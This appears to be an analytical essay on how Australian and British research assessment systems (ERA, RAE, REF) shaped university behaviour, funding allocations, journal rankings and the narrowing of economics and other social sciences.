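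Several people alleged that universities did such things. The Conversation's *Are Australian universities getting better at research or at gaming the system* describes how a university might reclassify civil engineering research as chemical engineering. It also reports that at one university, almost half of the papers submitted for one profession's discipline were written by people outside that profession and published in journals unrelated to the discipline, which made the field look larger. The article does not name the universities.

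In 2012 the National Tertiary Education Union (NTEU), which represents university staff, studied the effects of ERA. It surveyed 39 senior research administrators and held focus groups and interviews at a handful of universities. New Matilda's news report on the results, *Unis 'Game' The Rules On Research*, quotes the union's definition of gaming: exploiting the rules of classification to improve "apparent, though not actual, performance". The abstract of the NTEU's *Impact of ERA research assessment on university behaviour and their staff* calls the study exploratory. The study can show that people inside universities worried about strategic coding, but it is too small to show how common the practice was.

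The Australian Research Council, which ran ERA, replied that universities had coded only 6 per cent of outputs for the 2012 round outside the field where one would first expect them. Many of those choices were probably legitimate, since research often spans several fields. But a low national percentage does not rule out hiding weak fields, because a university near the threshold needs to move very few outputs. If the university in the example submitted 3,000 outputs, the eleven articles would be less than 0.4 per cent of them. The 6 per cent figure also excludes strategic choices among the codes a journal already had, since any of those codes would be expected.

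Duryea confirms part of the allegation but rejects the label. She writes that research offices reviewed the codes researchers had chosen, and that reaching the threshold in fields where the university claimed to be active was a high priority. She calls this strategic reassignment and thinks expert assessors would notice a nonsensical code. Universities also had little choice of code for most journals. On an early version of the official list, only about a quarter of journals had two codes and about 6 per cent had three.

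A reader of Duryea's article objected that if universities were hiding fields, it should be noticeable. In 2012 four universities were active in all 22 broad fields and nine more in 20 or 21, so they could hardly have hidden many. But a university could still hide one of the 157 narrower fields inside a broad one. A better test would be to count the narrow fields just below and just above the threshold. If universities were hiding weak work, unusually many fields should have had 45 to 49 articles, especially fields where those articles had few citations.

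Little money depended on the results. The *Consultation Paper* puts the amount tied to ERA in 2016 at A$10.1 million, or 0.6 per cent of the government's research block grant. As with Norway's publication points, universities appear to have worked on their scores mainly for reputation and internal management. Recoding does not change the research, so any direct damage is to the ratings. For example, applicants who compare two universities' ratings in chemical engineering may be comparing one department with a mixture of two.

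Journals can benefit from their category in the same way. By Butler's figures, a journal needed almost twice as many citations per paper to reach the top quarter in chemistry as in mathematics. A journal of mathematical chemistry whose average fell between the two cutoffs would be in the top quarter in mathematics but not in chemistry. Azerbaijan's agency gives points for papers in the top half of a category, and Chinese universities paid bonuses according to rank within a discipline, so authors had reason to prefer journals in easier categories. Editors therefore have a motive to ask for an easier category, but the motive alone is weak evidence that they do. A journal can also end up in an odd category because of its name, as the *Australian Journal of Management* did.

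### What a star is worth

In England, categories determine funding more directly, through the formula for quality-related funding. Until 2008 the Research Assessment Exercise gave each submission a single overall rating. In 2008–09 a department rated 4 had a funding weight of 1, one rated 5 had a weight of 3.18, and one rated 3a received no funding. Radcliffe, in *The history and future of QR funding for research*, recalls how universities modelled where these sharp drops in funding might fall. One weak researcher too many could lower a department from 4 to 3a and cost it seven years of funding.

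RAE 2008 replaced the single rating with a profile, so a department with some weak work could still earn money for its good work. According to Stockhammer and colleagues, the first funding weights were 1 for two-star work, 3 for three-star and 7 for four-star. After REF 2014 they were 0, 1 and 4.

Consider two departments of equal size in the same subject. In department A, 30 per cent of the work has four stars, 40 per cent three and 30 per cent two. In department B, the shares are 10, 40 and 50 per cent. Under the first weights, A earned 0.3 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1, or 3.6 points per head, and B earned 2.4. After REF 2014, A earned 1.6 and B earned 0.8. With the weights that Radcliffe gives for the years between, the whole sequence looks like this:

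| Period | Weights for 2*, 3*, 4* | A, points per head | B, points per head | B's share of their joint income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weights after RAE 2008 | 1, 3, 7 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 40% |
| 2010–11 | 1, 3, 9 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 38% |
| 2011–12 | 0.294, 3, 9 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 2012–13 | 0, 1, 3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 35% |
| From 2015–16 | 0, 1, 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 33% |

When the total number of points falls and the government keeps the budget the same, each point is worth more money. If these were the only two departments and they shared £6 million a year, A's income would rise from £3.6 million to £4 million. B's would fall by a sixth, from £2.4 million to £2 million, even though its research and grades had not changed.

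As the table shows, HEFCE, the English funding council at the time, stopped funding two-star work in 2012–13, not after REF 2014 as is commonly said. After REF 2014, the council raised the weighting of four-star to three-star work from 3:1 to 4:1 because the amount of highly rated work had grown. *Funding for universities and colleges for 2013-14 to 2015-16* (2015) reported 70 per cent more four-star work and 24 per cent more three-star work than in 2008, while the research budget stayed the same in cash. At the old weighting, each piece of four-star work would have earned much less, and the increase offset part of that fall.

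HEFCE warned that the two exercises were not directly comparable, partly because REF 2014 assessed impact for the first time. Selection may also have contributed to the rise, since a department can improve its grades without improving its research by submitting only its better work. Stockhammer and colleagues report that most universities responded to the funding rules by leaving out work they did not expect to earn at least three stars.

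Steeper weights favour departments with a lot of four-star work, but the share of quality-related funding going to the Russell Group, an association of large research universities, fell from 71 per cent in 2007–08 to 68 per cent in 2021–22. Radcliffe's modelling of the REF 2021 results suggested that it could drop to 64 per cent. Other universities were submitting more work that earned high grades, which more than offset the effect of the steeper weights.

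### Four pots

The funder divides the budget among subjects before allocating any of it by star rating. The REF groups its units of assessment under four main panels, which cover medicine and life sciences (A), physical sciences and engineering (B), social sciences (C), and arts and humanities (D). Each panel has a separate budget, so a department competes for money only with others under the same panel.

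For 2015–16, HEFCE set the size of each panel's pot by its volume of three-star and four-star work, adjusted for cost. It then divided each pot among the panel's units on the same basis, except that four-star work counted four times. UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide* gives the cost weights as 1.6 for laboratory and clinical subjects, 1.3 for intermediate ones and 1.0 for the rest. If the social sciences' share of the country's good research grew, their pot would grow at the expense of the others.

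After REF 2021 that link disappeared. Research England (2022), which had taken over HEFCE's research funding, first split the £1,266 million budget among outputs, impact and environment by their REF weights. It then divided each part among the four panels in the same proportions as the year before, which dated from REF 2014. The new grades affected only how the money was divided within each panel's share. UKRI, Research England's parent body, was still using the 2014 proportions in August 2026.

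Economics lost funding as a result. Hunt, Low and Smith (2022), in *Understanding REF funding allocations in 2022*, calculated that its funding fell by 16 per cent in real terms, to £11.9 million, although its total measured quality (the number of staff multiplied by their weighted grades) had risen by 58 per cent. Total quality in business and management, which shares the same pot, had risen by 139 per cent. If those were the only two subjects in a pot and had started out equal, economics' share of the money would have fallen from 50 per cent to 40.

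Much of the growth in business came from a new rule that universities had to submit all staff with significant responsibility for research. Business schools had previously left many people out, and the number of staff they submitted doubled, while the number in economics grew by 22 per cent. The University of Oxford's economists improved their average grade but lost 44 per cent of their funding allocation, according to EdCentral, and the London School of Economics came top in the subject but lost a third.

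Hunt and colleagues estimated that economics would have received £18 million a year, about £6 million more than it did, if money had followed quality across all subjects instead of being divided into fixed pots. That difference became the headline figure. Times Higher Education's *Anger as social sciences lose cash to STEM under REF rule change* (2023) presented it as the loss compared with the 2014 rules, together with £145 million that had supposedly moved from the social sciences and humanities to the sciences.

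Those figures are probably much too high as estimates of what the old rules would have done. HEFCE's rules gave extra weight to expensive subjects when they set the pots, and the £18 million calculation seems to leave this out. It gives panel B 24.7 per cent of the money, close to its 24.2 per cent share of the staff. With weights of up to 1.6 for laboratory subjects, panel B's share of the money would have been considerably larger. Radcliffe, who modelled the REF 2021 results before Research England changed the rules, expected the sciences' share of funding to fall from about 64 per cent to about 61, a shift of roughly £40 million. The calculation by Hunt and colleagues implies a fall to 53 per cent.

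On Radcliffe's figures, economics would have received about £13 million or £14 million under the old rules. The fixed pots would then have cost it £1 million or £2 million a year, and most of its relative decline would have come from competition with faster-growing subjects in its own pot. Hunt and colleagues also give a third comparison, in which economics keeps its previous share of the whole budget and receives £15.7 million, although no rule guaranteed it that share.

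The loss to economists was smaller still, because many of them work in business schools. In 2021, 40 per cent of the 3,682 outputs the economics panel assessed came from submissions to business and management, where funding rose. Research England also pointed out that universities need not pass the grant on to departments in the proportions the formula uses.

Research England's *Funding budgets for 2022-23 to 2024-25* (2022) justified the fixed proportions by citing the need for stability and the contribution all disciplines make to national life. Low objected that funding under the REF is supposed to follow quality and had not done so. He assumes that four stars mean the same in sociology as in physics. Hunt and colleagues themselves doubt that grades are comparable across disciplines, and find the 2021 results hard to reconcile with that assumption. Without fixed proportions, a panel that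 graded its own subject generously would draw money to it from every other subject.

Fixed pots prevent this between the four main panels, much as field normalisation prevents biologists from outscoring mathematicians by writing longer reference lists. They also share field normalisation's weakness, since a main panel whose research really has improved gets no more money for it. Nor do they stop generous grading from shifting money within a pot. The main panels compare the shares of four-star work across their subjects, which offers some protection, but an economics panel that marks more harshly than its neighbours still shifts money to business schools.

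The funder had overridden the results before, although some press coverage described the fixed shares as a first. After RAE 2008 produced a smaller share of activity in science, HEFCE cut other subjects' funding to protect the sciences' share. Times Higher Education's *Research intelligence* put the cost to the humanities and social sciences at about £50 million a year. The scheme required HEFCE to decide what counted as a science, and in 2010 it protected half of the funding for geography and psychology.

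## Journal rankings and the narrowing of disciplines

The REF's funding pots limit how much money each subject can win. Within a subject, departments compete on the research they submit, and many judge that research by the journal that published it. Journal lists make this easy, because anyone can look up a journal's tier.

British business schools mostly use the ABS list, now called the Academic Journal Guide. Its compilers combine citation figures with specialists' opinions and their own editorial judgement. In the 2010 edition they sorted journals into five tiers, from 1 ("modest standard") to 4* ("world elite"). *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2011) quotes the guide's stated purposes, which include showing academics where best to publish and helping committees with appointments and promotions, so the tiers were meant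 to be targets.

In 1989 A. M. Diamond used citation counts to name 27 core economics journals, all of them mainstream. Many British economists came to believe that the RAE's economics panel relied on the Diamond list, which had no official status.

Universities can use these lists to choose what they submit, even though the REF's panels are not allowed to use them for grading. REF 2014 asked for four outputs per person. If a lecturer has written five articles and the best is in a tier 2 journal, her head of department may submit the other four. The panel then never sees her best article, so it cannot correct the mistake. The head may also use the list to cut eighty applicants for a post to ten. *The REF is driving the narrowing of UK social sciences* (Pardo-Guerra, 2022) reports that some departments ask their staff to draw up lists of suitable journals themselves.

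### Lee's account of British economics

Heterodox economists work outside the neoclassical mainstream, in schools such as post-Keynesian, Marxian and feminist economics. From 1997 the economist Frederic Lee argued that research assessment was driving them out of British economics departments. *The UK research assessment exercise and the narrowing of UK economics* (Lee, Pham and Gu, 2012) describes the process as a loop. The Royal Economic Society, the profession's main body in Britain, suggested most of the names for the economics panel of the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE). The panel rated departments, which then looked at which publications were associated with high ratings, hired people who could produce more of them, and supplied members for the next panel.

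Of the 30 economists who served on the panel over four rounds, 28 were mainstream. In 2008, 53 per cent of the work panel members submitted was in Diamond journals, compared with 39 per cent of all the work submitted. Lee and his colleagues think the members shared a view of good economics that the Diamond journals also represented. They do not claim that the panel marked by the list, but think the results were much the same as if it had.

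| Submissions to the economics panel | 1992 | 2001 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles, as a share of all submissions | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| Diamond articles, as a share of journal articles | 31% | 32% | 44% |
| Diamond articles, as a share of all submissions | 18% | 28% | 39% |
| Correlation between a department's Diamond share and its rating | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The 1992 figures cover only 840 of that year's 1,842 submissions. Taken at face value, the table shows that the Diamond share of all submissions rose until 2001 because economists submitted articles instead of books and chapters. The Diamond share of the articles hardly changed over that period and rose only after 2001. But the RAE asked for up to two publications per person in 1992 and up to four in 2001. Economists may therefore already have been writing more Diamond articles by 2001, even though these made up about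 the same share of the articles they submitted.

Over the same period, heterodox work fell from 3.2 per cent of submissions to 1 per cent. Six of the 33 departments that entered in 2001 listed heterodox or Islamic economics among their research areas, but none of the 28 that entered in 2008 did. Between 1996 and 2012 the number of heterodox economists in departments with a research rating fell by 70 per cent, while the number working outside economics departments more than tripled. Lee and his colleagues use the word "elimination", which is fair for the rated economics departments but not for British universities as a whole.

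Lee and his colleagues also argue that departments did this intentionally. There is good evidence that departments wanted Diamond articles, since 19 of the 25 leading and middling departments named particular Diamond journals as world-class in their submissions. Wanting those articles is different from wanting to be rid of post-Keynesians, though the effect on a post-Keynesian applicant may be the same. There is much less evidence for the further claim that the exercise brought economics into line with the interests of the state. Lee and his colleagues concede in a footnote that mainstream economics arguably served the state badly in the financial crisis.

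The last row of the table bears most directly on Strathern's sentence. The Diamond list's correlation with the panel's ratings rose, though it should have fallen if the list had become a worse measure as economists aimed at it. Economics seems to have been remade to fit the measure, much as in the earlier thought experiment, where a ministry's journal list came to agree with its history panel after the local historians had gone. However, Lee and his colleagues correlated ranks in the first two rounds and actual scores in 2008, when the RAE had also replaced its single rating with a finer profile. Either change could have raised the correlation.

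### Nineteen journals

Stockhammer and colleagues counted how many of the articles submitted to four REF 2014 subject panels appeared in each journal. They then tested how well journal standing predicted each university's average grade for outputs.

| Unit of assessment | Articles | Journals | Journals supplying half the articles | Variation in grades explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2,388 | 279 | 19 | 86–89% |
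| Business | 11,668 | 1,346 | 68 | 79–85% |
| Politics | 3,082 | 688 | 52 | 61% |
| History | 2,832 | 834 | 63 | 59% |

Three quarters of the economics articles came from 60 journals, 55 of which were in tier 3 or higher of the ABS list. Economists had many other places to publish. A standard international index lists 560 journals in economics and econometrics, compared with 432 in politics and international relations.

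For economics, the prediction from the ABS list is roughly

output grade = 1.14 × average ABS tier − 0.80

One formula predicts 2.62 stars for a university whose articles average tier 3, and 3.19 for one whose articles average 3.5. It accounts for 86 per cent of the variation among 28 universities, and a similar formula based on a journal impact measure accounts for 89 per cent. For politics and history, the formulas also include ratings of book publishers. In a later blog post about the published version of the study, Stockhammer reports that impact factors alone account for 80 per cent of the variation in economics and 58 per cent in politics.

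These figures are averages, which hide the many papers whose grades differed from their journal's tier, so they don't show that the panel graded journals instead of papers. Pidd and Broadbent, whose work Stockhammer and his colleagues summarise, had the business panel's grades for 1,000 individual outputs. About half received the grade that matched their journal's ABS tier, one in seven received a higher grade, and more than a third received a lower one. Papers from tier 4 journals averaged 3.2 stars, and those from tier 1 journals averaged 1.9.

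A rough calculation shows how both findings can be true. The average economics submission contained about 93 outputs. If the panel's grade for a paper typically differs at random by 0.7 of a star from the grade its journal would suggest, these differences mostly cancel over 93 papers, leaving a typical error of 0.07 in the average. Universities' averages had a spread of 0.35, so the list would still explain about 95 per cent of the variation in them. A panel could therefore read every paper, often disagree with the list about individual papers, and still produce averages that look as if they came from the list.

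The same arithmetic makes the list unreliable for hiring. A committee that uses it to judge an applicant by four papers has a typical error of 0.35 of a star, as large as the whole spread between universities. The list works best for comparing departments, but the rules forbid panels to use it for that. Universities freely use it to compare people, the task for which it works worst.

Stockhammer and his colleagues also looked for heterodox economics, using a published list of journals open to it. Those journals supplied 56 of the 2,388 economics articles, but 42 of the 56 came from the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*. When they went through that journal's articles, they found mostly game theory and laboratory experiments, and nothing they would call heterodox. Excluding it left 14 articles, less than 1 per cent of the total.

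Many more articles from the journals on the list went to politics and business. Some of these belong there, such as the 41 in *New Political Economy* that universities submitted to politics. The *Cambridge Journal of Economics* is a better test, because its subject is plainly economics. Universities submitted 46 of its articles to business, seven to politics and four to economics. The business panel received almost five times as many articles in all as the economics panel, but the journal's articles still made up more than twice as large a share of its submissions.

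The ABS list cannot explain this by itself. Its 2015 edition puts the *Cambridge Journal of Economics* in tier 3, the same tier as *Games and Economic Behavior*, which supplied 78 articles to the economics panel. A department that followed the list strictly would have treated the two alike. More probably, the authors already worked in business schools, or departments expected the economics panel to mark the journal down. The list does matter for many other heterodox journals. It puts *Feminist Economics* and the *Journal of Post Keynesian Economics* in the lowest two tiers, and work graded below three stars earns no money.

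Because the study covers one round, it cannot show whether journal standing became a better or worse guide to quality. Its results fit Lee's account of a discipline remade around its leading journals, but they would also fit one in which those journals simply publish the best work.

### Better journals or a worldwide trend?

Stockhammer accepts in his blog post that top journals may be a valid sign of quality. One argument against this is that most journal rankings depend on citations, which go disproportionately to mainstream journals. In a sample that Stockhammer and his colleagues cite, 47.5 per cent of the citations from 13 leading heterodox journals went to 13 leading mainstream ones, but only 3 per cent of the mainstream journals' citations went to the heterodox ones. Heterodox economists therefore raise the standing of mainstream journals when they cite them, but receive few citations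 in return. However, better journals would also receive more citations than they gave, so the imbalance doesn't settle whether the rankings reflect quality.

Critics of mainstream economics think the 2008 financial crisis provided an outside check on journal rankings. Stockhammer and his colleagues point to eleven authors who arguably foresaw it, none of whom had published that research in a leading economics journal. The example is suggestive, but it relies on authors chosen after the crash. A fair comparison would also count the heterodox economists who predicted crises that never came.

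The other objection to Lee is that British economics would have narrowed anyway. A review of Pardo-Guerra's work in the London Review of Books notes that the top economics journals are American and neoclassical, and that they attract ambitious economists everywhere. Lee and his colleagues don't compare Britain with another country, but their figures allow a partial comparison within Britain. The number of heterodox economists fell steeply in departments with a research rating but stayed about the same in those without, whereas a worldwide change of taste should have affected both. The comparison is imperfect, because rated departments also compete harder for international reputation and some departments left the rated group during the period. Still, it suggests that the RAE contributed to the narrowing beyond the effect of the worldwide trend.

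### Innovation studies on a business school list

A list can also disadvantage work that belongs to no single discipline. Rafols and his colleagues compared publications from 2006 to 2010 by three innovation studies units, at Edinburgh, Sussex and Manchester, with those by the business schools of London, Warwick and Imperial College. Innovation studies examines how new technologies arise and spread. Several British units in the field had joined or formed links with business schools, so the business panel was likely to judge them.

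They first had to measure how interdisciplinary each unit was. Their main measure of diversity is

Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of a unit's papers in subject category i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between categories i and j, which is larger when their citation patterns are less alike. The result is the average distance between two papers picked at random. For example, using invented distances, a unit with half its papers in economics and half in finance, at a distance of 0.3, has a diversity of 0.15. A unit with half in economics and half in ecology, at a distance of 0.9, has a diversity of 0.45. Counting categories would give both units a score of two.

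A business school could score high on diversity just by housing economists and health researchers who never read each other. Rafols and his colleagues therefore also measured coherence, which is higher when a unit's papers cite across distant fields. Imperial, for example, had a research group in healthcare management, but few citations linked it to the school's other social science. A third measure, intermediation, was the extent to which a unit published in journals that lie between established disciplines. The innovation units scored as more interdisciplinary than the business schools on all three measures. Their diversity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.60 to 0.72 for the business schools.

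In the ABS ranking, by contrast, the diversity of the journals in each tier falls from 0.78 in tier 1 to 0.57 in the top tier, 4*, whose 21 journals mostly cover management, business and finance. Some of that fall is due to the small number of journals in the top tier. The next table compares the six units, counting 4* as 5.

| | Mean ABS tier | Citations per paper | Adjusted for field | Adjusted for citing papers |
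|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (innovation) | 2.82 | 2.69 | 1.67 | 0.18 |
| Sussex (innovation) | 2.65 | 5.11 | 2.79 | 0.12 |
| Manchester (innovation) | 2.54 | 3.50 | 2.10 | 0.09 |
| Imperial (business) | 3.36 | 5.30 | 3.34 | 0.13 |
| Warwick (business) | 3.01 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 0.07 |
| London (business) | 3.92 | 5.04 | 3.60 | 0.11 |

Every business school ranks above every innovation unit by ABS tier. Sussex is level with London on citations, and Manchester is ahead of Warwick. The usual field normalisation puts London and Imperial in front again. The method in the last column divides each citation by the number of references in the citing paper, so a citation from a field with long reference lists counts for less. This puts Edinburgh first. Rafols and his colleagues prefer this method for interdisciplinary work because nobody has to assign the paper to a field.

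None of the citation columns is precise, because the papers had less than five years to collect citations and some had only months. The study also covered only six units, and four of the five researchers worked at the Sussex one. Still, the ABS list shows a consistent gap that the citation measures do not, though the list may not be its original cause. Rafols and his colleagues also suggest that mainstream journals may be more likely to reject an interdisciplinary paper than an equally good disciplinary one, and better tiers would not help an author whose paper was rejected.

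On this evidence, the ABS list is a poor measure of one kind of research, but its use as a target did not make it so. Business academics compiled it for their own subject, and it probably never suited a paper on energy policy. The study found no significant trend in its measures over the five years, so the data do not show that innovation researchers had changed their work to suit the list.

Only about half of the Sussex unit's papers were in journals on the list, so a researcher there would have had to write about eight articles to have four that counted. Writing on a more conventional subject would have been easier, which gave researchers a reason to switch. Rafols and his colleagues cite a study by Goodall that suggests work on subjects such as climate change might disappear if many people did so. Goodall found that the top 30 business and management journals published about 31,000 papers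 over several decades, of which nine were on climate change.

### Sixteen thousand careers

Pardo-Guerra, who worked in the sociology department of the London School of Economics during REF 2014, looked for such changes across whole disciplines. For his book *The Quantified Scholar*, he followed more than 16,000 academics in anthropology, economics, politics and sociology from the early 1980s to 2018. He used the affiliations on their papers to track where they worked and more than 70,000 abstracts to identify what they studied.

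Pardo-Guerra compared the abstracts using a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together. He set the number of topics at 40 (Ollion, 2024, *Review Essay on Pardo-Guerra's The Quantified Scholar*). One sociologist's work might then be 60 per cent labour markets and 40 per cent migration. From these profiles he calculated how similar each person was to their colleagues, how typical each department was of its discipline, and how far apart departments were from each other.

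He found that people whose work resembled their colleagues' were more likely to leave, as were people in unusual departments. They tended to move to jobs where they fitted their discipline's norm more closely, a pattern he calls epistemic sorting. Departments have become much more similar since the 1990s.

That fall alone does not mean that a discipline has lost any ideas. Four departments of four people each might specialise in industrial sociology, religion, crime and the family respectively. If they swap staff until each department has one of each specialist, the distance between departments drops to zero, but the country still has the same sixteen sociologists doing the same research. The country may have lost something else, because four specialists on religion in the same department can train students and argue with each other in a way that they cannot when scattered.

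Pardo-Guerra's evidence on language suggests that the research changed as well. In economics, politics and sociology, researchers came to use concepts in more standard ways. Economists who wrote about "risk" in the 1980s often meant hazards such as obesity, but now the word tends to appear near "portfolio" and "equity". British sociology departments have become about as alike as economics departments were in the 1980s. Pardo-Guerra lacked adequate data on language in anthropology, but he said in *Q&A with Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, Author of The Quantified Scholar* (Au, 2022) that the British discipline had moved towards American models over the previous 15 to 20 years, and that job applicants now did better with a book from Chicago or Duke than with one from Oxford or Cambridge.

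Some of the evidence for a link to research assessment comes from academics' careers. According to the London Review of Books, people whose university left them out of a submission were 39 per cent more likely to move before the next round, though some may already have been about to leave. The rest of the evidence comes from interviews in which academics said their managers' interpretation of the REF had influenced their research more than the REF itself. Pardo-Guerra thinks prestige mattered more to universities than money, which fits what happened with publication points in Norway.

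His former department shows how a score can rise much faster than research improves. In 2008 it submitted 38 people and came twentieth in sociology, with an average of 2.4 stars. In 2014 it submitted fewer than 25, scored 3.1 and came eighth. The assessors had also treated gaps in the department's coverage as a weakness, which gave it a reason to become more like other departments.

Ollion doubts that 40 topics suit four disciplines of such different sizes, and points out that the meanings of words drift over three decades. His larger doubt is whether research evaluation caused the narrowing. French sociology also lost its division into rival schools around 2000, although academic performance was measured far less there. British universities were expanding in the 1970s and could hire unusual people, but later they had few jobs to offer. They also came to compete for students, which may have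 led each department to cover a bit of everything. Several pressures pushed in the same direction during this period, and every British department faced all of them.

Pardo-Guerra finds that the REF seems to have affected departments in the middle of the rankings most, because those at the top already met its standards and those at the bottom had little hope of gaining. This is slight evidence that assessment caused the sorting, since a shortage of jobs should not produce that pattern, though competition for students might. The timing of moves towards the norm could provide a sharper test. If assessment caused the sorting, these moves should cluster in the year or two before each submission deadline, and France should show no such cycle.

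Another reviewer, Saltelli (2024), in *The Impossible Moderation of Pardo-Guerra*, is surprised that a book on this subject never mentions Goodhart's law. The omission is reasonable because Pardo-Guerra studied what social scientists write and where they work, and did not test whether star grades had become less accurate. His results fit a field that has come to resemble its measure, especially as the most typical departments tended to score highest. If other departments copied them and received higher grades as a result, the panels would have had no reason to think anything had gone wrong.

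## When subject categories redraw disciplines

British universities can enter their staff in a different subject unit in each round of assessment, and many have stopped entering their economists in the economics unit. In 2018 Poland's government issued a list of disciplines that left out anthropology.

### Leaving the economics unit

Johnston and Reeves (2014), in *Economics is becoming an elite subject for elite UK universities*, counted 60 universities that submitted work to the economics unit in 1992 and 35 in 2008. Their later study, *An investigation into the role played by research assessment* (2018), gives 28 for 2014, and REF 2021 lists 25. The new universities, mostly former polytechnics that gained university status in or after 1992, made about a dozen of the submissions in 1992, three in 2008 and none in 2014.

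Older universities have since stopped submitting to the economics panel too. Birmingham, Glasgow and Sheffield, all members of the Russell Group, submitted in 2014 but not in 2021. One new university, Northampton, did submit in 2021, with the equivalent of 8.5 full-time staff. The panel rated 5 per cent of its submission three-star and none four-star.

Many of the universities that left moved their economists to the business and management unit. Suppose a university has 15 economists and 60 business academics. If it enters the economists separately, they get their own published profile, which newspapers rank against those of the London School of Economics and Warwick. If it enters all 75 under business, the economists make up a fifth of a larger profile and outsiders can't pick out their grades. The two units share a funding pot, so if both panels would grade the economists' work alike, the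 university earns about the same either way.

A low rank in economics also became harder to avoid as other universities left. *An investigation into the role played by research assessment* describes a hypothetical university that gets the same score in two rounds but comes 28th out of 60 in the first and 28th out of 28 in the second. If it then leaves too, the university in 27th place becomes last. Departures from the bottom can therefore continue even if no department gets worse and both panels apply the same standard. A low-scoring department could more easily avoid the bottom ranks in the business unit, which at least 75 universities entered in 2014.

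Many economists believe that the business panel is also more generous, but the evidence is mixed. In 2008 the business panel referred 1,240 outputs to the economics panel, which also received just over 3,000 directly. Economists therefore read much of the work that universities had entered under business. A university that switched units could not count on avoiding their judgement of each paper, though it did avoid a separate published result. The economics panel thought the referred work was generally weaker, and said the same in 2014. This suggests that stronger departments stayed in the economics unit, but it does not show that the business panel was lenient.

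Johnston and Reeves also checked whether universities benefited from switching. Of the 23 that left the economics unit and already had an entry in business, 13 got a better business result in the next round, nine got the same and one did worse. Johnston and Reeves are right to be cautious, because business results may have been improving anyway. A fair test would compare these universities with others whose business schools had not recently absorbed a group of economists.

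### Who leaves after a poor result

Thirty-five universities left the economics unit between 1992 and 2014, and two of them left twice. Until 2001 the panels rated departments from 1 to 5, with 5* as the highest rating, and no department rated 5 or 5* withdrew from the next round. Universities with lower ratings reacted differently to the same result. Five left after a rating of 4, but 21 others received a 4 in at least one round and stayed.

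In *Assessing research performance in UK universities* (2017), Johnston and Reeves explain these decisions by a threshold, the lowest score a university will accept before it withdraws support from a subject. They judge how far a department falls short by comparing its score with the rest of its university (the internal gap) and with the same subject elsewhere (the external gap). For example, an economics department that scores 2.5 at a university averaging 2.8 has an internal gap of −0.3. If economics departments nationally average 2.7, its external gap is −0.2. Negative gaps of either kind were closely related to withdrawal from the next round.

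*Research assessment and the hollowing out of the economics discipline* (2025), an article in *Metrics*, applies both comparisons to economics and business over the five rounds from 1992 to 2014. Both predicted whether a university would enter the same unit again. The external comparison was particularly important, which fits the idea that managers worry about league tables. Universities might tolerate one poor result, but repeated poor results raised the risk of withdrawal in both subjects.

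Universities were significantly more likely to withdraw from economics than from business at the same level of performance. In *Research in UK universities* (2019), Johnston and Reeves had similarly found that managers were more willing to tolerate poor results in business. One possible reason is that business schools attract many students. Another is that a university can add its economists to its business submission, but has no larger and less conspicuous unit in which to put a whole business school. The difference between the subjects could therefore arise even if both panels were equally strict.

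The *Metrics* article also found that new universities were more likely than old ones with similar scores to enter a unit again, perhaps because the older universities had reputations to protect. This is consistent with new universities' complete disappearance from economics by 2014, because they generally had lower scores in that subject and low scores predict withdrawal. The estimate also covers business, where new universities still made 46 per cent of the submissions in 2014.

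This evidence does not prove that the poor result caused the withdrawal. If a department's three best researchers retire, its score may fall and its university may stop supporting it, even if no one publishes a ranking. Still, the relation appears over several rounds and in two different comparisons, and the results gave managers information about research they would have struggled to judge themselves. It is reasonable to conclude that assessment influenced many of these decisions, but not that it explains all of them.

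### Have economists moved into business research?

The number of submissions shows only where universities entered their economists. Their research may not have changed, since an economist who studies wages can go on studying them in a business school. To find out whether research had shifted, Banal-Estanol and colleagues looked at the subjects of the journals in which people at 81 British universities published between 2001 and 2014.

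To estimate what would have happened without the REF, they compared each British university with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of American universities whose combined record from 2001 to 2008 was similar. They used mixtures because no single American university closely resembles, say, Leicester. The comparison covered 2009 to 2014, when British universities were preparing for the first REF. Suppose economics made up 20 per cent of papers for both a British university and its mixture in the first period. If it then fell to 15 per cent at the British university and 16 per cent in the mixture, the estimated effect of the REF is a fall of one percentage point, because the other four points would probably have been lost without it.

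Economics became a smaller share of economics and business papers in both Britain and the United States. The British share was on average about 2.5 percentage points higher than that of the American mixtures in each year from 2009 to 2014, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Banal-Estanol and colleagues therefore found no sign that the REF had pushed British research as a whole from economics towards business.

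They found a different pattern when they separated the universities that stayed in the economics unit from six that submitted to it in 2008 but not in 2014. The next table shows their six-year totals as yearly averages. A "top" journal is in tier 3 or above of the Academic Journal Guide.

| Difference from American mixtures, in percentage points a year | Stayed in economics | Left economics |
|---|---|---|
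| Economics papers as a share of all papers | +2.8 | −6.5 |
| Share of economics papers in top journals | +2.0 | −7.6 |
| Share of business papers in top journals | +11.8 | −4.4 |

Of these figures, only the stayers' gain in business journals and the leavers' decline in top economics journals are statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence for the decline is fairly weak, because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The gap between the two groups is clearer, and it favours the stayers on all three measures. The universities that moved their economists into business did not gain in top business journals either, so they do not seem to have been investing in business research instead.

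The results for Britain as a whole and for the six leavers are compatible, because the leavers are a small part of the total. If economics lost 6.5 points at six universities and nothing at the other 75, the average for all 81 would fall by about half a point. The estimate is too uncertain to detect a change that small.

The absence of an overall shift is also compatible with the long decline in submissions. The number of universities making submissions had already fallen by 25 by 2008, and the study measures only what the REF added to the effect of the earlier RAE. If the RAE moved researchers out of economics in the 1990s, the study's baseline would already include that change. Banal-Estanol and colleagues also left out universities with fewer than ten papers a year in the two subjects, where economics research was probably most likely to disappear. Their result is therefore good evidence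 against a general move out of economics after 2008, but weak evidence about what happened to economics at small, new universities.

They suggest that leaving the unit may itself have damaged economics research. A university with no economics result left to defend may spend less on economists, and good economists may not want to join a department without a separate identity. This is plausible, but the six universities that left also had the lowest average scores in the 2008 exercise and may already have been losing their best people. Outsiders don't know exactly when each university decided to switch. With only six universities, a few resignations could produce much of the decline.

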